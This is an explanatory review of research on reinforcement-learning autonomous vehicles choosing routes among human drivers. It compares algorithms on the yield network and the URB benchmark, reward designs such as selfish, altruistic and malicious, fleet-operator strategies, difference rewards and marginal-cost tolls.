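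A single learner finds the short route. The other 21 drivers never change their routes, so each route takes the same time every day, and a few trips on each are enough. Psarou lists seven algorithms in the study of larger groups: IDQN, IPPO, MAPPO, VDN, QMIX, and independent and centralised versions of soft actor-critic, which adds a reward for choosing randomly. Psarou, Akman and colleagues reported in 2025 that with ten learners, only IPPO and MAPPO settled on the short route. They needed training that corresponds to several years of commuting. Some of the other methods began to fail at about four learners.

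The 2025 version of the study also reports a mean travel time of 39.5 seconds for one centralised method, well below the optimum of 53.1 seconds. If 53.1 seconds is the lowest possible average for the 22 drivers, 39.5 cannot be an average over all of them. It could be an average over some of the drivers, but it would then have to be compared with the optimum for those same drivers. The figure is therefore not evidence that centralised training beat the optimum.

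#### Why the number of learners matters

A made-up version of the network shows how ten learners can struggle with a choice that is easy for one. In this version, the learners leave one after another. The long route always takes 64 seconds. The short route takes 53 seconds, plus 4 seconds for each earlier learner on the long route, because those cars have priority at the junction.

The first three vehicles are always better off on the short route, where the second and third need at most 57 and 61 seconds. For the fourth and later vehicles, the better route depends on what the others do. The tenth needs 53 seconds on the short route if all the earlier learners also take it, and 89 if they all take the long one. The only equilibrium has all ten on the short route.

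Untrained vehicles choose roughly at random. The short route then takes an average of 65 seconds for the seventh vehicle and 71 for the tenth, so the last four vehicles correctly learn to prefer the long route. But the first six learn to prefer the short route, which makes the short route faster for the last four as well. By then those four rarely try it, and their networks may need many exploratory trips to reverse the preference. In SUMO the order is less strict, because a vehicle on the long route can also delay one that left earlier.

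#### Which explanations the experiments tested

Psarou and colleagues tested some of the possible causes by changing the experiment, and others remain arguments.

| Possible cause | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles are learning at the same time | The number of learners | One learner succeeded, and some methods failed from about four |
| Vehicles learn without sharing information | The algorithm, independent or centralised | One of each kind settled on the short route |
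| Traffic differs from day to day | Departure times | The vehicles did not reach the optimum |
| Humans respond to the vehicles | Whether humans keep adapting | No separate result in Psarou's summary |
| The reward ignores delays to others | The reward, in a later study | Training was faster |
| Simulated humans differ from real ones | Nothing | Untested |

The first explanation has the best support, since one learner and ten learners face the same roads and the same best route. The second is weaker than it may seem. IPPO and MAPPO both settled, though only MAPPO shares information, and QMIX and VDN failed despite training centrally. The two successful methods both use PPO's limit on policy changes, which may be why they worked, but they also differ from QMIX and VDN in how they explore and reuse old trips. A direct test would vary c and keep everything else fixed.

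### When departures vary and humans adapt

Psarou also describes a harder version of the yield network, in which departure times vary and the humans keep adjusting their routes. The vehicles did not converge to the optimum even after extensive training, which Psarou attributes to the random variation.

Random variation in travel times slows learning even when a vehicle's surroundings otherwise stay the same. Suppose a vehicle's two routes differ by 3 seconds on average, and travel times on the one it rarely uses vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. Even if the vehicle knows its usual route well, it needs about 45 trips on the other to be reasonably confident of the difference. At an exploration rate of 0.01, where it picks either route at random on 1% of days, those trips take about 9,000 days. Deep-learning experiments often begin with much more exploration, but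 the other vehicles are then choosing at random too, so the vehicle learns from travel times in traffic that won't last.

Varying the departure times can also change which routes are optimal. In the deterministic version, enumeration showed that all ten vehicles should take the short route. If a vehicle leaves later on some days and meets more priority traffic, the best policy might send it over the long route on those days. A policy that takes the departure time as an input could then outperform any fixed route. The experimenter must recompute the equilibria, averaging travel times over many departure patterns, before concluding that the vehicles failed to converge.

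When human drivers also adapt, they add learners whose learning rule the operator doesn't control. Each vehicle has ten possible sources of change, counting itself, when the twelve humans are fixed on the short route, and 22 when they adapt. But adapting humans may also help traffic settle sooner, because if they switch to a route that the vehicles have left empty, they remove the vehicles' incentive to return to it. The yield network gives no clear evidence either way, because Psarou reports only one outcome for the harder version.

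In a repeat of the experiment on the far larger road network of Ingolstadt, Germany, the vehicles again didn't converge to the optimum, and travel times kept varying. Nobody can enumerate every combination of route choices on a network of that size to find the optimum, so the continuing variation is a more dependable finding than the failure to reach the optimum.

### Three real towns

The URB benchmark tests whether the difficulties on small networks also arise on real ones. Akman and colleagues report results for three of its 29 networks: Saint-Arnoult and Provins in France, and Ingolstadt. In each town, autonomous vehicles replaced 40% of the human drivers and trained for 6,000 episodes with IQL, IPPO, MAPPO or QMIX.

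In *Urban Routing Benchmark for RL-equipped Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, only one of the twelve combinations of town and algorithm, QMIX in Saint-Arnoult, beat the human baseline. The published figures come from the best of three runs, which favours the algorithms. Akman, Psarou and colleagues add in their conference slides that QMIX did not beat the humans consistently.

IPPO and MAPPO succeeded on the yield network and QMIX did not, so an operator could not rely on either experiment's ranking of algorithms for other networks. QMIX's group reward might explain its advantage in Saint-Arnoult, but Akman and colleagues did not isolate that effect.

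QMIX did worse in Saint-Arnoult than a rule that involves no learning and sends each autonomous vehicle along the route that would be fastest on empty roads. The rule also did better than the humans in Provins, but not in Ingolstadt.

Such a rule can work very badly on congested roads. In the example with the main road and the bypass, the main road takes 10 minutes when empty, so the rule would send all 40 autonomous vehicles there. If 36 humans also stay on it, the trip takes 25.2 minutes and total travel time rises by 11%. The rule's success in two towns suggests that traffic there is light enough for distance and speed limits to matter more than other drivers' choices.

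The human baseline may also be easy to beat. URB's simulated humans never explore, so a single slow trip can make a driver abandon the best route permanently. A vehicle that ignores experience and takes the route that is fastest on empty roads would correct that mistake. In a town where many humans have abandoned their best routes, an algorithm could beat the baseline without bringing traffic close to a user equilibrium, let alone the system optimum.

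### Whether other methods would do better

Better tuning might have improved the algorithms' results. Deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, the size of the network and the exploration schedule, so a poor result with one set of values doesn't rule out a good result with another. The empty-road rule supports this explanation in Saint-Arnoult and Provins, because it shows that better, very simple policies existed there and the vehicles failed to find them in 6,000 episodes. It offers no such evidence in Ingolstadt, where the humans may already have been close to the best that 40% of the vehicles could achieve.

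However, more tuning requires another complete training run for each new set of values, so an experimenter who tries 50 sets uses 300,000 simulated days. That is feasible on a computer, but it helps on real roads only if the values that work in the simulator also work in the city.

#### Choosing at every junction

URB's vehicles choose a complete route before they leave. In a Markov routing game, a driver instead chooses the next link at each junction and can react to a queue ahead. Wang and colleagues cite several earlier studies that apply reinforcement learning to these junction-by-junction decisions.

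A vehicle that chooses its route link by link doesn't need a fixed list of routes. It also gets more feedback, since a trip over ten links produces ten travel times instead of one. But it has to learn to evaluate each link in light of the rest of the trip. Other vehicles can also change routes along the way, so a driver who turns off to avoid a queue may run into others who did the same.

#### Replacing the other drivers with an average

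Mean-field methods reduce what each learner has to know by replacing the individual choices of all the others with a summary, such as the share of drivers on each road. In the two-route example this loses nothing, because only the number of drivers on the main road matters, not who they are. A learner needs only that number, so 100 drivers are no harder to handle than 10.

The summary works less well when it matters who the other drivers are. On the yield network, five cars on the long route may delay a particular driver badly or not at all, depending on when they reach the junction. A finer summary, such as the number of cars on each road in each minute, would keep some of this timing information. Mean-field methods also don't remove non-stationarity, because the average keeps changing while the drivers are learning.

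#### One controller for every vehicle

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem of simultaneous learners by using only one. A central program receives travellers one at a time and assigns each a route to minimize total travel time. The cost functions are known and fixed, and every traveller takes the assigned route, so the program's environment does not change while it learns.

The program still has to plan ahead, as the Braess network with six cars shows. The study's travel times match a network in which each narrow road takes 10 minutes per car on it, each wide road takes 50 minutes plus one minute per car, and the middle link takes 10 minutes plus one minute per car. A controller that doesn't plan ahead would give each driver the route that adds least to the total travel time so far.

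| Driver | Added by the best outer route (min) | Added by the cross route (min) | Route assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 31 | cross |
| 2 | 81 | 73 | cross |
| 3 | 101 | 115 | up |
| 4 | 101 | 135 | down |
| 5 | 123 | 155 | up |
| 6 | 123 | 175 | down |

The total is 552 minutes, or 92 per driver, the same as in the user equilibrium. The best total is 498 minutes, with three drivers on each outer route. To reach it, the controller has to send the first driver over an outer route, which adds 61 minutes, even though the empty cross route would add only 31. A driver on the cross route takes up space on both narrow roads that later drivers will need.

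Wang and colleagues train a deep Q-network to make these assignments. Its inputs are each link's current traffic, travel time and marginal travel time, which includes the delay to others. After each assignment, its reward is the negative of the chosen route's marginal travel time. It reached the optimum of 498 minutes on the six-car network after about 240 episodes.

On the test network with 1,700 travellers, the result depended on how many routes were listed for each pair of origin and destination. With the ten shortest routes, total travel time stayed 3.49% above the optimum, hardly better than the user equilibrium. With fifteen, the difference fell to 0.75%, possibly because the ten-route list left out roads used in the optimum. The best version came within 0.35% of the optimum, reducing total travel time by about 3.6% from the user equilibrium, out of a possible 3.9%.

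One version of the program explores by drawing routes from an assignment that the method of successive averages improves after each episode, rather than choosing them uniformly at random. It therefore tries sensible combinations more often, and it learned quickly. But successive averages can solve the same problem by itself when the cost functions are known, so the approach would be more useful in a simulator or on live roads, where nobody has tested it in this form.

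The result also depends on drivers following their assigned routes. In the six-car optimum, a driver who switched from an outer route to the cross route would shorten their own trip by two minutes and lengthen the other five drivers' trips by a total of 28 minutes. Wang and colleagues assume that nobody does this, and they note that real drivers may ignore recommendations that make their own trip longer. An operator of autonomous vehicles could enforce the assignment within its own fleet. With several competing fleets, however, each controller would again be learning while the others were learning too.

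### Thousands of training days on real roads

URB's 6,000 training episodes amount to 24 years of commuting. A computer can run them in less than 17 hours if each simulated day takes ten seconds. The number of episodes is therefore a serious problem only if the vehicles have to do much of their learning in real traffic.

Psarou, Akman and colleagues argue in *Position*, the latest version of the yield-network study, that deep-learning vehicles will have to train among real human drivers. Nobody has an accurate model of how people choose routes, so a policy that works among simulated humans may fail among real ones. Training in the city would expose everyone to the vehicles' experiments and could increase congestion and emissions, while human drivers adapt in ways that are hard to predict.

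Holding human drivers' behavior fixed is a useful simplification in a simulator, but it would be impossible in a real city, where people would adapt much faster than the vehicles in these experiments learn. Wu and colleagues estimate that commuters' old expectations lose half their weight in about a month. Over thousands of days of training, human drivers would change their habits many times, and the city would open and close roads.

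The delays during training could also outweigh the later benefit. Suppose training adds one minute to the average trip for 1,000 working days, and the finished policies then save 20 seconds per trip. Drivers would need another 3,000 working days, or about 12 years, to recover the lost time.

Real operators would probably not need as many days as the simulated vehicles did. A fleet can pool its measurements, so a vehicle can learn a road's travel time that morning without driving on it. Operators can also train the policy in a simulator first and only correct it on the road. But even a fleet of 10,000 cars gets only one Tuesday morning rush hour per week. Those 10,000 trips precisely measure how traffic responded to that day's combination of routes, but provide much less information about how it would respond to a different one.

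Psarou and colleagues conclude that city authorities should work with machine-learning researchers to monitor and evaluate the routing algorithms that car companies propose. Small trials would give these authorities limited reassurance, because on the yield network a trial with one learning vehicle would have succeeded, but most of the same algorithms failed when ten vehicles learned at once.

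## Choosing between individual, group and system-wide rewards

The choice of reward sets a vehicle's goal and determines how clearly the reward reflects the effect of the vehicle's own choice of route. A reward can be good in one respect and poor in the other.

In the two-route example at its system optimum, a bypass driver who switches to the main road saves 5.8 minutes but raises total travel time by 0.2 minutes. A reward based on the learner's own travel time strongly encourages this switch, even though it makes the system worse. Basing the reward on total travel time discourages the switch, but only very weakly. If four other drivers try the main road on the same day, the total rises by five minutes, and the learner cannot tell how much of the increase it caused.

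### Six rewards for the same vehicles

Akman and colleagues express a range of aims in one formula. Each autonomous vehicle tries to minimize

φ₁T(own) + φ₂T(group) + φ₃T(other) + φ₄T(all)

T(own) is the vehicle's own travel time. The other three terms are the average travel times of the autonomous vehicles, of the human drivers, and of everyone. These averages include only trips that start within five minutes of the vehicle's departure, because the vehicle is assumed to have a negligible effect on other trips. Six sets of weights define six behaviours.

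| Behaviour | Own (φ₁) | Autonomous vehicles (φ₂) | Human drivers (φ₃) | Everyone (φ₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collaborative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Social | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Altruistic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With a negative weight, the vehicle gains when those drivers take longer. The name "altruistic" is slightly misleading, because an altruistic vehicle aims for the system optimum and gives its own trip the same weight as anyone else's.

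The experiment used SUMO and the road network of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. It had 1,200 drivers, two origins and two destinations, with three routes between each origin and destination. For the first 1,000 episodes, all drivers were simulated humans, who averaged past travel times and chose routes by a logit rule. Autonomous vehicles then replaced 377 of them, each with its own deep Q-network trained only on its own trips. The remaining humans stopped learning for 3,000 episodes while the vehicles trained, and resumed learning for the last 2,000. All the autonomous vehicles in a run had the same behaviour, and each behaviour had three runs.

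The next table compares average travel times in the last 100 of the 6,000 episodes with those in the last 100 before the vehicles arrived. Positive numbers mean shorter trips.

| Behaviour | Autonomous vehicles (%) | Human drivers (%) | Everyone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | +4.57 | −0.70 | +0.96 |
| Collaborative | +4.28 | −0.71 | +0.86 |
| Competitive | +4.59 | −0.75 | +0.93 |
| Social | +4.21 | −0.66 | +0.87 |
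| Altruistic | −23.06 | +0.27 | −7.06 |
| Malicious | −36.29 | −5.43 | −15.12 |

Selfish vehicles shortened their own trips and slightly lengthened those of human drivers. Psarou and colleagues found the same pattern in Ingolstadt with a different learning algorithm. When 40% of the vehicles there were autonomous and selfish, their trips became 3.74% shorter and human drivers' trips 1.66% longer.

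In Csömör, the selfish vehicles gained by crowding onto the best routes. As a result, some human drivers travelling between one origin and destination moved to the slowest of the three routes. In every case, some groups of human drivers lost time while others were unaffected or even gained, so there were large differences that the averages don't show.

### Why four of the rewards gave the same result

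The selfish, collaborative, competitive and social vehicles finished within 0.4 percentage points of each other, too close to rank from three runs. The formula gave very little weight to other vehicles, so these results don't show that weighting others more heavily would make little difference.

If the 1,200 drivers left at an even rate, about 200 would start within five minutes of any given vehicle. A social vehicle's reward gives a weight of 0.5 to its own travel time and 0.5 to the average travel time of those 200. One minute of another driver's time therefore has a weight of 0.0025 (0.5/200), while a minute of its own has a weight of 0.5025, about 200 times as much. For a collaborative vehicle, which averages over roughly 63 other autonomous vehicles, the ratio is about 64.

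In the two-route example, a social vehicle on the bypass at the system optimum would still switch to the main road, because switching improves the first half of its reward by 2.9 minutes and worsens the second half by 0.001 minutes. The vehicle would stay only if the reward used the total delay to others instead of an average, or gave the average a far larger weight.

The competitive reward has a similar problem with scale. Akman and colleagues note that competitive vehicles had the least stable learning curves, which they attribute to a more complex task. But part of the difference may come from the reward's scale, because the competitive reward doubles the vehicle's own travel time, and doubling a number quadruples its squared error.

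### Why a system-wide reward is hard to learn from

The most surprising result is that altruistic vehicles, whose reward depended only on everyone's travel time, made the average trip 7.06% longer. Selfish vehicles made it 0.96% shorter.

One likely explanation is the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out how much one agent's action contributed to a shared result. For illustration, suppose a vehicle can save 10 seconds by taking a better route, and its choice affects nobody else. The travel times of the 200 drivers in its average also vary independently from day to day, each with a standard deviation of 20 seconds.

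| | Reward is own travel time | Reward is the 200-driver average |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the better route | 10 s | 0.05 s |
| Typical daily variation | 20 s | 1.4 s |
| Trips needed on each route | 32 | 6,400 |

Averaging the reward over 200 drivers shrinks the difference between the two routes by a factor of 200, but it shrinks the variation only by the square root of 200, about 14. A vehicle that learns from the average therefore needs 200 times as many trips to tell the routes apart. The last row gives the number of trips after which the difference is twice its standard error.

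The Csömör vehicles made far fewer random choices than that. They began by choosing at random 99% of the time, and this exploration rate fell by 0.2% per episode, so each vehicle made about 495 random choices, or 165 per route. In this illustration, that is plenty for a vehicle to learn from its own travel times but far too few to learn from the average. Each vehicle made only about one of those choices in the final 2,000 episodes, after the humans started learning again. Each neural network also learned from only the last 256 trips.

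Small errors in judging routes add little travel time on such a network, but a vehicle that can't learn how its routes rank may settle on a bad one. On empty roads, a vehicle that picked randomly among the three Csömör routes would take 62% longer than one on the fastest route, averaged over the four combinations of origin and destination.

The learning curves fit this explanation. The prediction error of the altruistic vehicles fell steadily to a low level, although their rewards improved less steadily than those of any other group. An average over 200 drivers barely changes from day to day, so a network can predict it well without learning anything about the vehicle's own routes. Falling prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle with a shared reward is learning which routes to choose.

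Both assumptions in the illustration are too simple. Drivers on the same roads get delayed together, and shared delays don't cancel out in an average, so the real variation may be well above 1.4 seconds. But a vehicle that stays out of a queue saves time for everyone behind it, so its effect on the average may be much larger than 0.05 seconds.

The results for malicious vehicles suggest that the second point matters. Their reward was also an average, though only over human drivers, so it should have been nearly as hard to learn from. Yet they lengthened human trips by 5.43%, while altruistic vehicles, which also took poor routes, left human trips almost unchanged, so the malicious vehicles must have learned something. Akman and colleagues point to a long route that has priority where it meets the others near the destination. A vehicle on that route can hold up a queue of human drivers, and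 an effect on that many people is easier to detect.

The experiment did not separate the credit problem from other causes. The altruistic vehicles may also have failed to coordinate, since a good split of traffic requires only some of them to take slower routes, and that split had to emerge from 377 separate networks. A direct test would give the altruistic reward to a single vehicle and keep everyone else's routes fixed. If that vehicle learned well as the only learner but failed when the other 376 were also learning, their changing choices would explain the failure. QMIX's value decomposition is meant to give each learner a clearer measure of its contribution to a shared result, as are difference rewards, which compare the system with and without a given vehicle.

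### A beach where the shared reward won

A shared reward doesn't always fail. *MOMALAND* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test problems for agents with several objectives, compared individual and team rewards on a beach-crowding problem. Tourists choose among five sections of a beach by staying where they are or moving to the next section. One version has 50 tourists and a capacity of three per section, and another has 100 tourists and a capacity of five.

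Each tourist is an independent Q-learner. Half of the reward depends on crowding and half on how evenly a section mixes two types of tourist. With x tourists in a section of capacity ψ, the crowding part is

x · exp(−x/ψ)

which is highest when x equals ψ. Under the individual reward, tourists receive the value of their own section. Under the team reward, they all receive the sum over the five sections. In both versions of the problem, the tourists with the team reward did better, which reproduced an earlier finding by Mannion and colleagues.

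The first of several differences from Csömör that could explain this is how much harm the individual reward does. With 50 tourists split evenly, ten to a section, nobody can improve their crowding reward by moving, so the even split is an equilibrium for that part of the reward. Each section then contributes 0.36, for a total of 1.78. The highest possible total is 4.41, with three tourists in each of four sections and the other 38 in the fifth. The mixture part can be 1.50 in the first case and 1.62 in the second, so it hardly changes the comparison. Learners who follow their individual rewards therefore tend towards an outcome far below the best, and even a team reward that is hard to learn from can improve on it.

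The individual reward may have been much less harmful in Csömör's road network. Akman and colleagues give no system optimum for Csömör, but on the 13-junction test network, perfect coordination could save at most 3.9% of the equilibrium travel time. If Csömör is similar, a system-wide reward could have improved travel times there only slightly, but could have made them much worse.

One tourist's effect on the total reward at the beach is also easier to detect than one driver's effect on total travel time. Suppose three sections have three tourists each, a fourth has five, and everyone else is in the fifth. If one tourist moves from the fourth section to the fifth, the total crowding reward rises by 0.11, or 2.6%. If 200 drivers have three-minute trips, saving ten seconds in total cuts their combined travel time by less than 0.03%. The beach has no random traffic, so all variation in the reward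 comes from the other tourists' choices.

A third difference is the scoring. Felten and colleagues judged both groups by the team reward, which only one group was trying to maximize. That is reasonable if the team reward is what society wants, but this one adds up sections rather than people, so the 38 tourists in the packed section count no more than the three in a pleasant one. The average tourist has a crowding reward of 0.26 at the highest total and 0.36 at the even split. Total travel time on a road network, by contrast, counts every driver equally, so a state that was bad for three quarters of them could not score so well.

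The team reward did not solve the beach problem either. The tourists scored higher early in training, while they were still moving at random, than later. Felten and colleagues conclude that independent learners need some further way to coordinate to keep a good arrangement once they reach it.

### Fleets that plan instead of learning

To find out what a goal does to traffic when learning is not an obstacle, one can give it to a planner that already knows how traffic responds. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, did this with 1,000 drivers and two routes. With q cars on it, a route takes

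t₀(1 + (q/Q)²)

minutes. The short route has t₀ = 5 and a capacity Q of 500, and the long one has t₀ = 15 and a capacity of 800. After 200 days, a centrally controlled fleet replaces some of the simulated humans. Each morning the operator predicts perfectly how many humans will take each route and calculates the best split for its own vehicles.

The operator's goal combines the total travel time of the fleet with that of the human drivers. A selfish fleet counts only its own travel time, an altruistic fleet counts only the humans', and a social fleet counts both equally. "Social" in this study corresponds to "altruistic" in the Csömör experiment. A malicious fleet tries to lengthen human trips regardless of its own travel time, while a disruptive fleet does the same but gives some weight to its own travel time.

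Each simulated human has a fixed taste for one route or the other and picks at random on 10% of days. If the humans' expected travel times match the actual ones, about 664 of them take the short route, which is then almost four minutes faster. The following averages come from solving the model's formulas under that assumption, for a fleet of 100 vehicles.

| Fleet goal | Cars on the short route | Fleet (min) | Human drivers (min) | Everyone (min) |
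|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fleet | 664 | – | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Selfish | 677 | 14.2 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| Social | 637 | 18.1 | 14.6 | 14.9 |

The selfish fleet sends all its vehicles over the short route and gains about 6%, while human drivers lose 1.6%. The social fleet sends all its vehicles over the long route. Its own trips become 20% longer, but human drivers gain 3.6% and the average trip becomes 1.2% shorter. Jamróz and colleagues found effects in the same directions in their simulations of small fleets.

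A social fleet that plans perfectly can lose nearly as much as the altruistic vehicles in Csömör, so their 23% loss does not by itself show failure. The problem is that human drivers gained only 0.27% from it. The goal of minimizing everyone's travel time can work, at least on two routes, when the fleet plans well.

The comparison cannot show which obstacle mattered most in Csömör. The planner has exact travel-time formulas, perfect predictions and control over the whole fleet, so it avoids both the credit problem and having to coordinate separate learners. The networks and fleet sizes also differ.

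#### The size of the fleet

A group reward makes a selfish operator account for the delay that each vehicle it adds to the short route causes its other vehicles there. Individual rewards leave this delay out, and it grows with the fleet. With 100 vehicles, the delay is too small to matter. A larger fleet starts sending some vehicles over the long route to protect the rest, which also frees space on the short route for human drivers. Jamróz and colleagues found that humans gained more than the fleet did when the fleet share was above about 25%.

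If the fleet includes every car, its selfish goal is the same as the social one, so it sends about 60% of the cars over the short route, which is the system optimum. Individually selfish vehicles would not do this, however many there were, because each one ignores the delay it causes to the others.

The size of the effect on human drivers also depends on how they choose routes. A selfish fleet gained most when drivers chose more by personal taste than by travel time, because that left a faster route for it to exploit. In very heavy traffic it could gain little. The study's preprint, *Social impact of CAVs* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2024), reports ten repetitions of the main experiment at selected fleet shares, with statistically significant changes in travel time (p < 0.001). Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the changes within the model, but the model simplifies roads and drivers.

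#### Goals that depend on other people's delays

Large malicious and disruptive fleets made traffic fluctuate from day to day and lengthened everyone's trips, including their own. A fleet's operator can change its routes overnight, while human drivers adjust their expectations gradually, so the operator can keep those expectations permanently out of date.

A company might choose such a goal because it can attract members. Jamróz and colleagues also let drivers join or leave the fleet when they expected to gain more than a minute, and the malicious and disruptive fleets attracted the most members. Drivers compare the fleet with driving themselves, so an operator can recruit by making independent driving worse. The selfish fleet, if it offered no benefit besides travel time, ended up with around 20% of drivers. At that size, its members had shorter trips than before, and human drivers had longer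 ones.

*Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) studies operators who pursue market share directly. Their fleets can vary the congestion on each route at random, so independent drivers never know which route will be slow, while fleet members can expect a better trip on average. The fleet's advantage comes partly from the uncertainty it creates for everyone else, which a city would miss if it checked only whether the fleet's own trips were fast.

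## Rewarding each driver for its effect on others

A reward based on a driver's own travel time leaves out the delay to others. A reward based on total travel time includes that delay, but mixes it with everything the other drivers do that day. The difference reward keeps only the part of the total that comes from the driver's own presence. If G is the performance of the system, here minus the total travel time, driver j receives

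D(j) = G(all) − G(all without j)

The second term is the performance on the same day if j had stayed home and everyone else had kept their routes. In the two-route example, with x drivers on the main road including j, j's own trip takes 10 + 0.2x minutes. Driver j also adds 0.2 minutes to each of the other x − 1 trips. The difference reward on the main road is therefore −(9.8 + 0.4x). On the bypass, where j delays nobody, it is always −22.

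### The same ranking as the system goal, with less noise

If only j changes route, the second term stays the same because it is calculated without j, so D(j) changes by exactly as much as G. Any such switch that raises j's difference reward therefore lowers total travel time by the same number of minutes.

Total travel time then works like Rosenthal's potential on any network. Even on the yield network, where Rosenthal's formula doesn't apply, drivers who switch routes one at a time to raise their difference rewards must eventually stop switching. The system optimum is always one of the outcomes where switching can stop.

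Drivers can also settle on routes that don't minimize total travel time. In the four-driver network of Awerbuch and colleagues, the total is ten minutes when everyone takes a detour and four when everyone drives directly. If one driver switches from the all-detour state to the direct road, the total rises to 11 or stays at ten, depending on the driver. The all-detour state is therefore an equilibrium under the difference reward as well. This equilibrium is fragile because two of the drivers can switch without changing the total, and after either of them does, another driver's switch lowers it to seven.

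The difference reward is also much easier to learn from. Suppose each of the other 99 drivers takes the main road with probability 0.6, which puts the traffic near the user equilibrium.

| Reward | Average on the main road | Average on the bypass | Typical daily variation | Trips needed on each route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the total travel time | −2,209.6 | −2,197.6 | 60 and 58 | about 190 |
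| Difference reward | −34.0 | −22.0 | 1.9 and 0 | 1 |

Both rewards favour the bypass by 12 minutes. The last column shows how many trips it takes for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Most of the variation in total travel time comes from trips that j does not affect, and the subtraction removes that variation.

### From data packets to drivers

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this idea at NASA in the late 1990s for any large group of learning programs with a common goal. In *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, Tumer and Wolpert (1999) call their version the wonderful life utility, after Frank Capra's film about a man who sees the world as it would be without him. Their calculation removes the agent's direct effects but does not account for how the other agents would have adapted to its absence, which would require a model of everyone's learning.

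Their agents were routers that send data packets through a network. One test used the Braess network on which six cars each take 92 minutes at equilibrium, with loads of one to four packets. The comparison was an idealized shortest-path rule, which knows the load everywhere and always picks the path that is cheapest at the moment. These are the average costs per packet over 20 runs:

| Load | Shortest path, no middle link | Shortest path, with middle link | Wonderful life utility, with middle link |
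|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| 3 | 66.5 | 73.0 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 87.4 | 73.4 |

The middle link makes shortest-path routing worse at loads of three or more. Routers that use the wonderful life utility still benefit from the link at a load of three, and lose less than 2% from it at a load of four.

However, these routers' learning method only looked up the most similar past situation, so Tumer and Wolpert let a version with full knowledge of the network make about half of the decisions. Without that help, the routers did about as well as the shortest-path rule on the Braess network and worse than it on the largest network. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the reward is well designed than that routers can learn from it.

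*Agent Reward Shaping for Alleviating Traffic Congestion* (Tumer and Agogino, 2006) tested rewards on two commuting problems, one where agents chose departure times and one where they chose routes. Agents given difference rewards, based on the same theory, reached 93–96% of the best possible performance. A system-wide reward gave 63–68%, barely more than the 62–64% from choosing at random, and purely local rewards gave 48–72%. Difference and system-wide rewards rank a driver's choices identically, so the large gap between their results must come from the credit problem rather than from different goals.

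Grunitzki, Ramos and Bazzan (2014) applied the idea to Q-learning drivers in *Individual versus difference rewards on reinforcement learning for route choice*. As Psarou and colleagues describe the method, each driver receives the system's reward minus what it would have been without that driver. Other versions subtract what the reward would have been if the driver had taken a default route. Both baselines give the driver's routes the same ranking, since neither depends on which route the driver took.

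### Marginal-cost tolls

A toll can give a selfish driver the same incentive. If x drivers use a link with travel time f(x), their total travel time is x·f(x), and a little more traffic raises it at the rate

f(x) + x·f′(x)

A new driver adds their own travel time to the total and also delays everyone already on the road. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed that drivers should pay for this delay. The toll formula treats each driver as a negligible part of the traffic, so it slightly overstates the delay. With 30 drivers on the main road, the toll is worth 6 minutes, but each driver delays the other 29 by exactly 5.8 minutes in total.

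On the Braess network, a narrow road used by a share x of the drivers costs x, so its toll is also x. The wide roads and the middle link have no toll. Travel time and toll together come to:

| Traffic | Up | Cross | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on cross | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Half on up, half on down | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Drivers now leave the all-cross state because the outer routes carry a smaller penalty. The even split, which is the system optimum, is now an equilibrium because no driver gains by switching. With 100 drivers, one who switched from up to cross would be the 51st on the second narrow road, and their penalty would rise to 2.02.

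Tolls alone leave the drivers no better off. At the even split, each bears 1.5 in travel time and 0.5 in tolls, the same total of 2 as at the selfish equilibrium. In the two-route example, 16 minutes plus a toll of 6 likewise equals the old 22. The whole benefit is in the toll revenue. Thirty drivers in that example pay 6 minutes' worth each, or 180 in total, which is exactly the travel time that the tolls save. If the city shared this money equally among all 100 drivers, each would be 1.8 minutes better off.

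#### A toll that drivers can work out themselves

Ramos, da Silva and colleagues (2018), in *Learning System-Efficient Equilibria in Route Choice Using Tolls*, found a way to calculate the toll without counting the traffic. Many standard cost functions have the form F + p·xᵏ, where F is the travel time on the empty road. The toll is then

x·f′(x) = k·p·xᵏ = k(f(x) − F)

The toll is k times the delay the driver has just experienced. On the main road, k is 1 and the trip takes 10 minutes when the road is empty, so a 16-minute trip has a toll of 6. With the Bureau of Public Roads formula, k is 4, so a trip that takes 12 minutes instead of 10 has a toll of 8. Each Q-learner subtracts the toll from its reward after the trip. Unlike the difference reward, calculating the toll doesn't require a second simulation or information about other drivers.

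Charging afterwards also keeps the toll accurate, because it can be based on that day's traffic. Suppose ten drivers choose between a road that always takes 10 minutes and one that takes one minute for each driver on it. The correct toll on the second road equals the number of drivers using it. If that road carries six drivers one day, ten the next and five the day after, and the city sets each day's toll from the previous day's traffic, the ten drivers pay 6 instead of 10, and the five pay 10 instead of 5.

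The shortcut works only if a driver's own delay reflects the delay it causes others, which isn't the case at a yield sign. The vehicle on the priority route that held up another by 9.6 seconds may have driven through without slowing down, so its toll would be close to zero.

Ramos and colleagues tested the tolls on 13 networks, with 10,000 episodes per run and 30 runs per setting. They also trained drivers with difference rewards and with plain Q-learning. The table shows how close the average travel time came to the system optimum, which is set at 100.

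| Network | Drivers | Own travel time | Tolls | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Braess network | 4,200 | 78.86 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Braess network with two origin–destination pairs | 4,200 | 66.68 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Synthetic network with 13 junctions | 1,700 | 99.64 | 99.97 | 99.97 |
| Sioux Falls, simplified | 360,600 | 98.66 | 99.50 | 99.39 |
| Average of all 13 | – | 89.71 | 99.96 | 99.95 |

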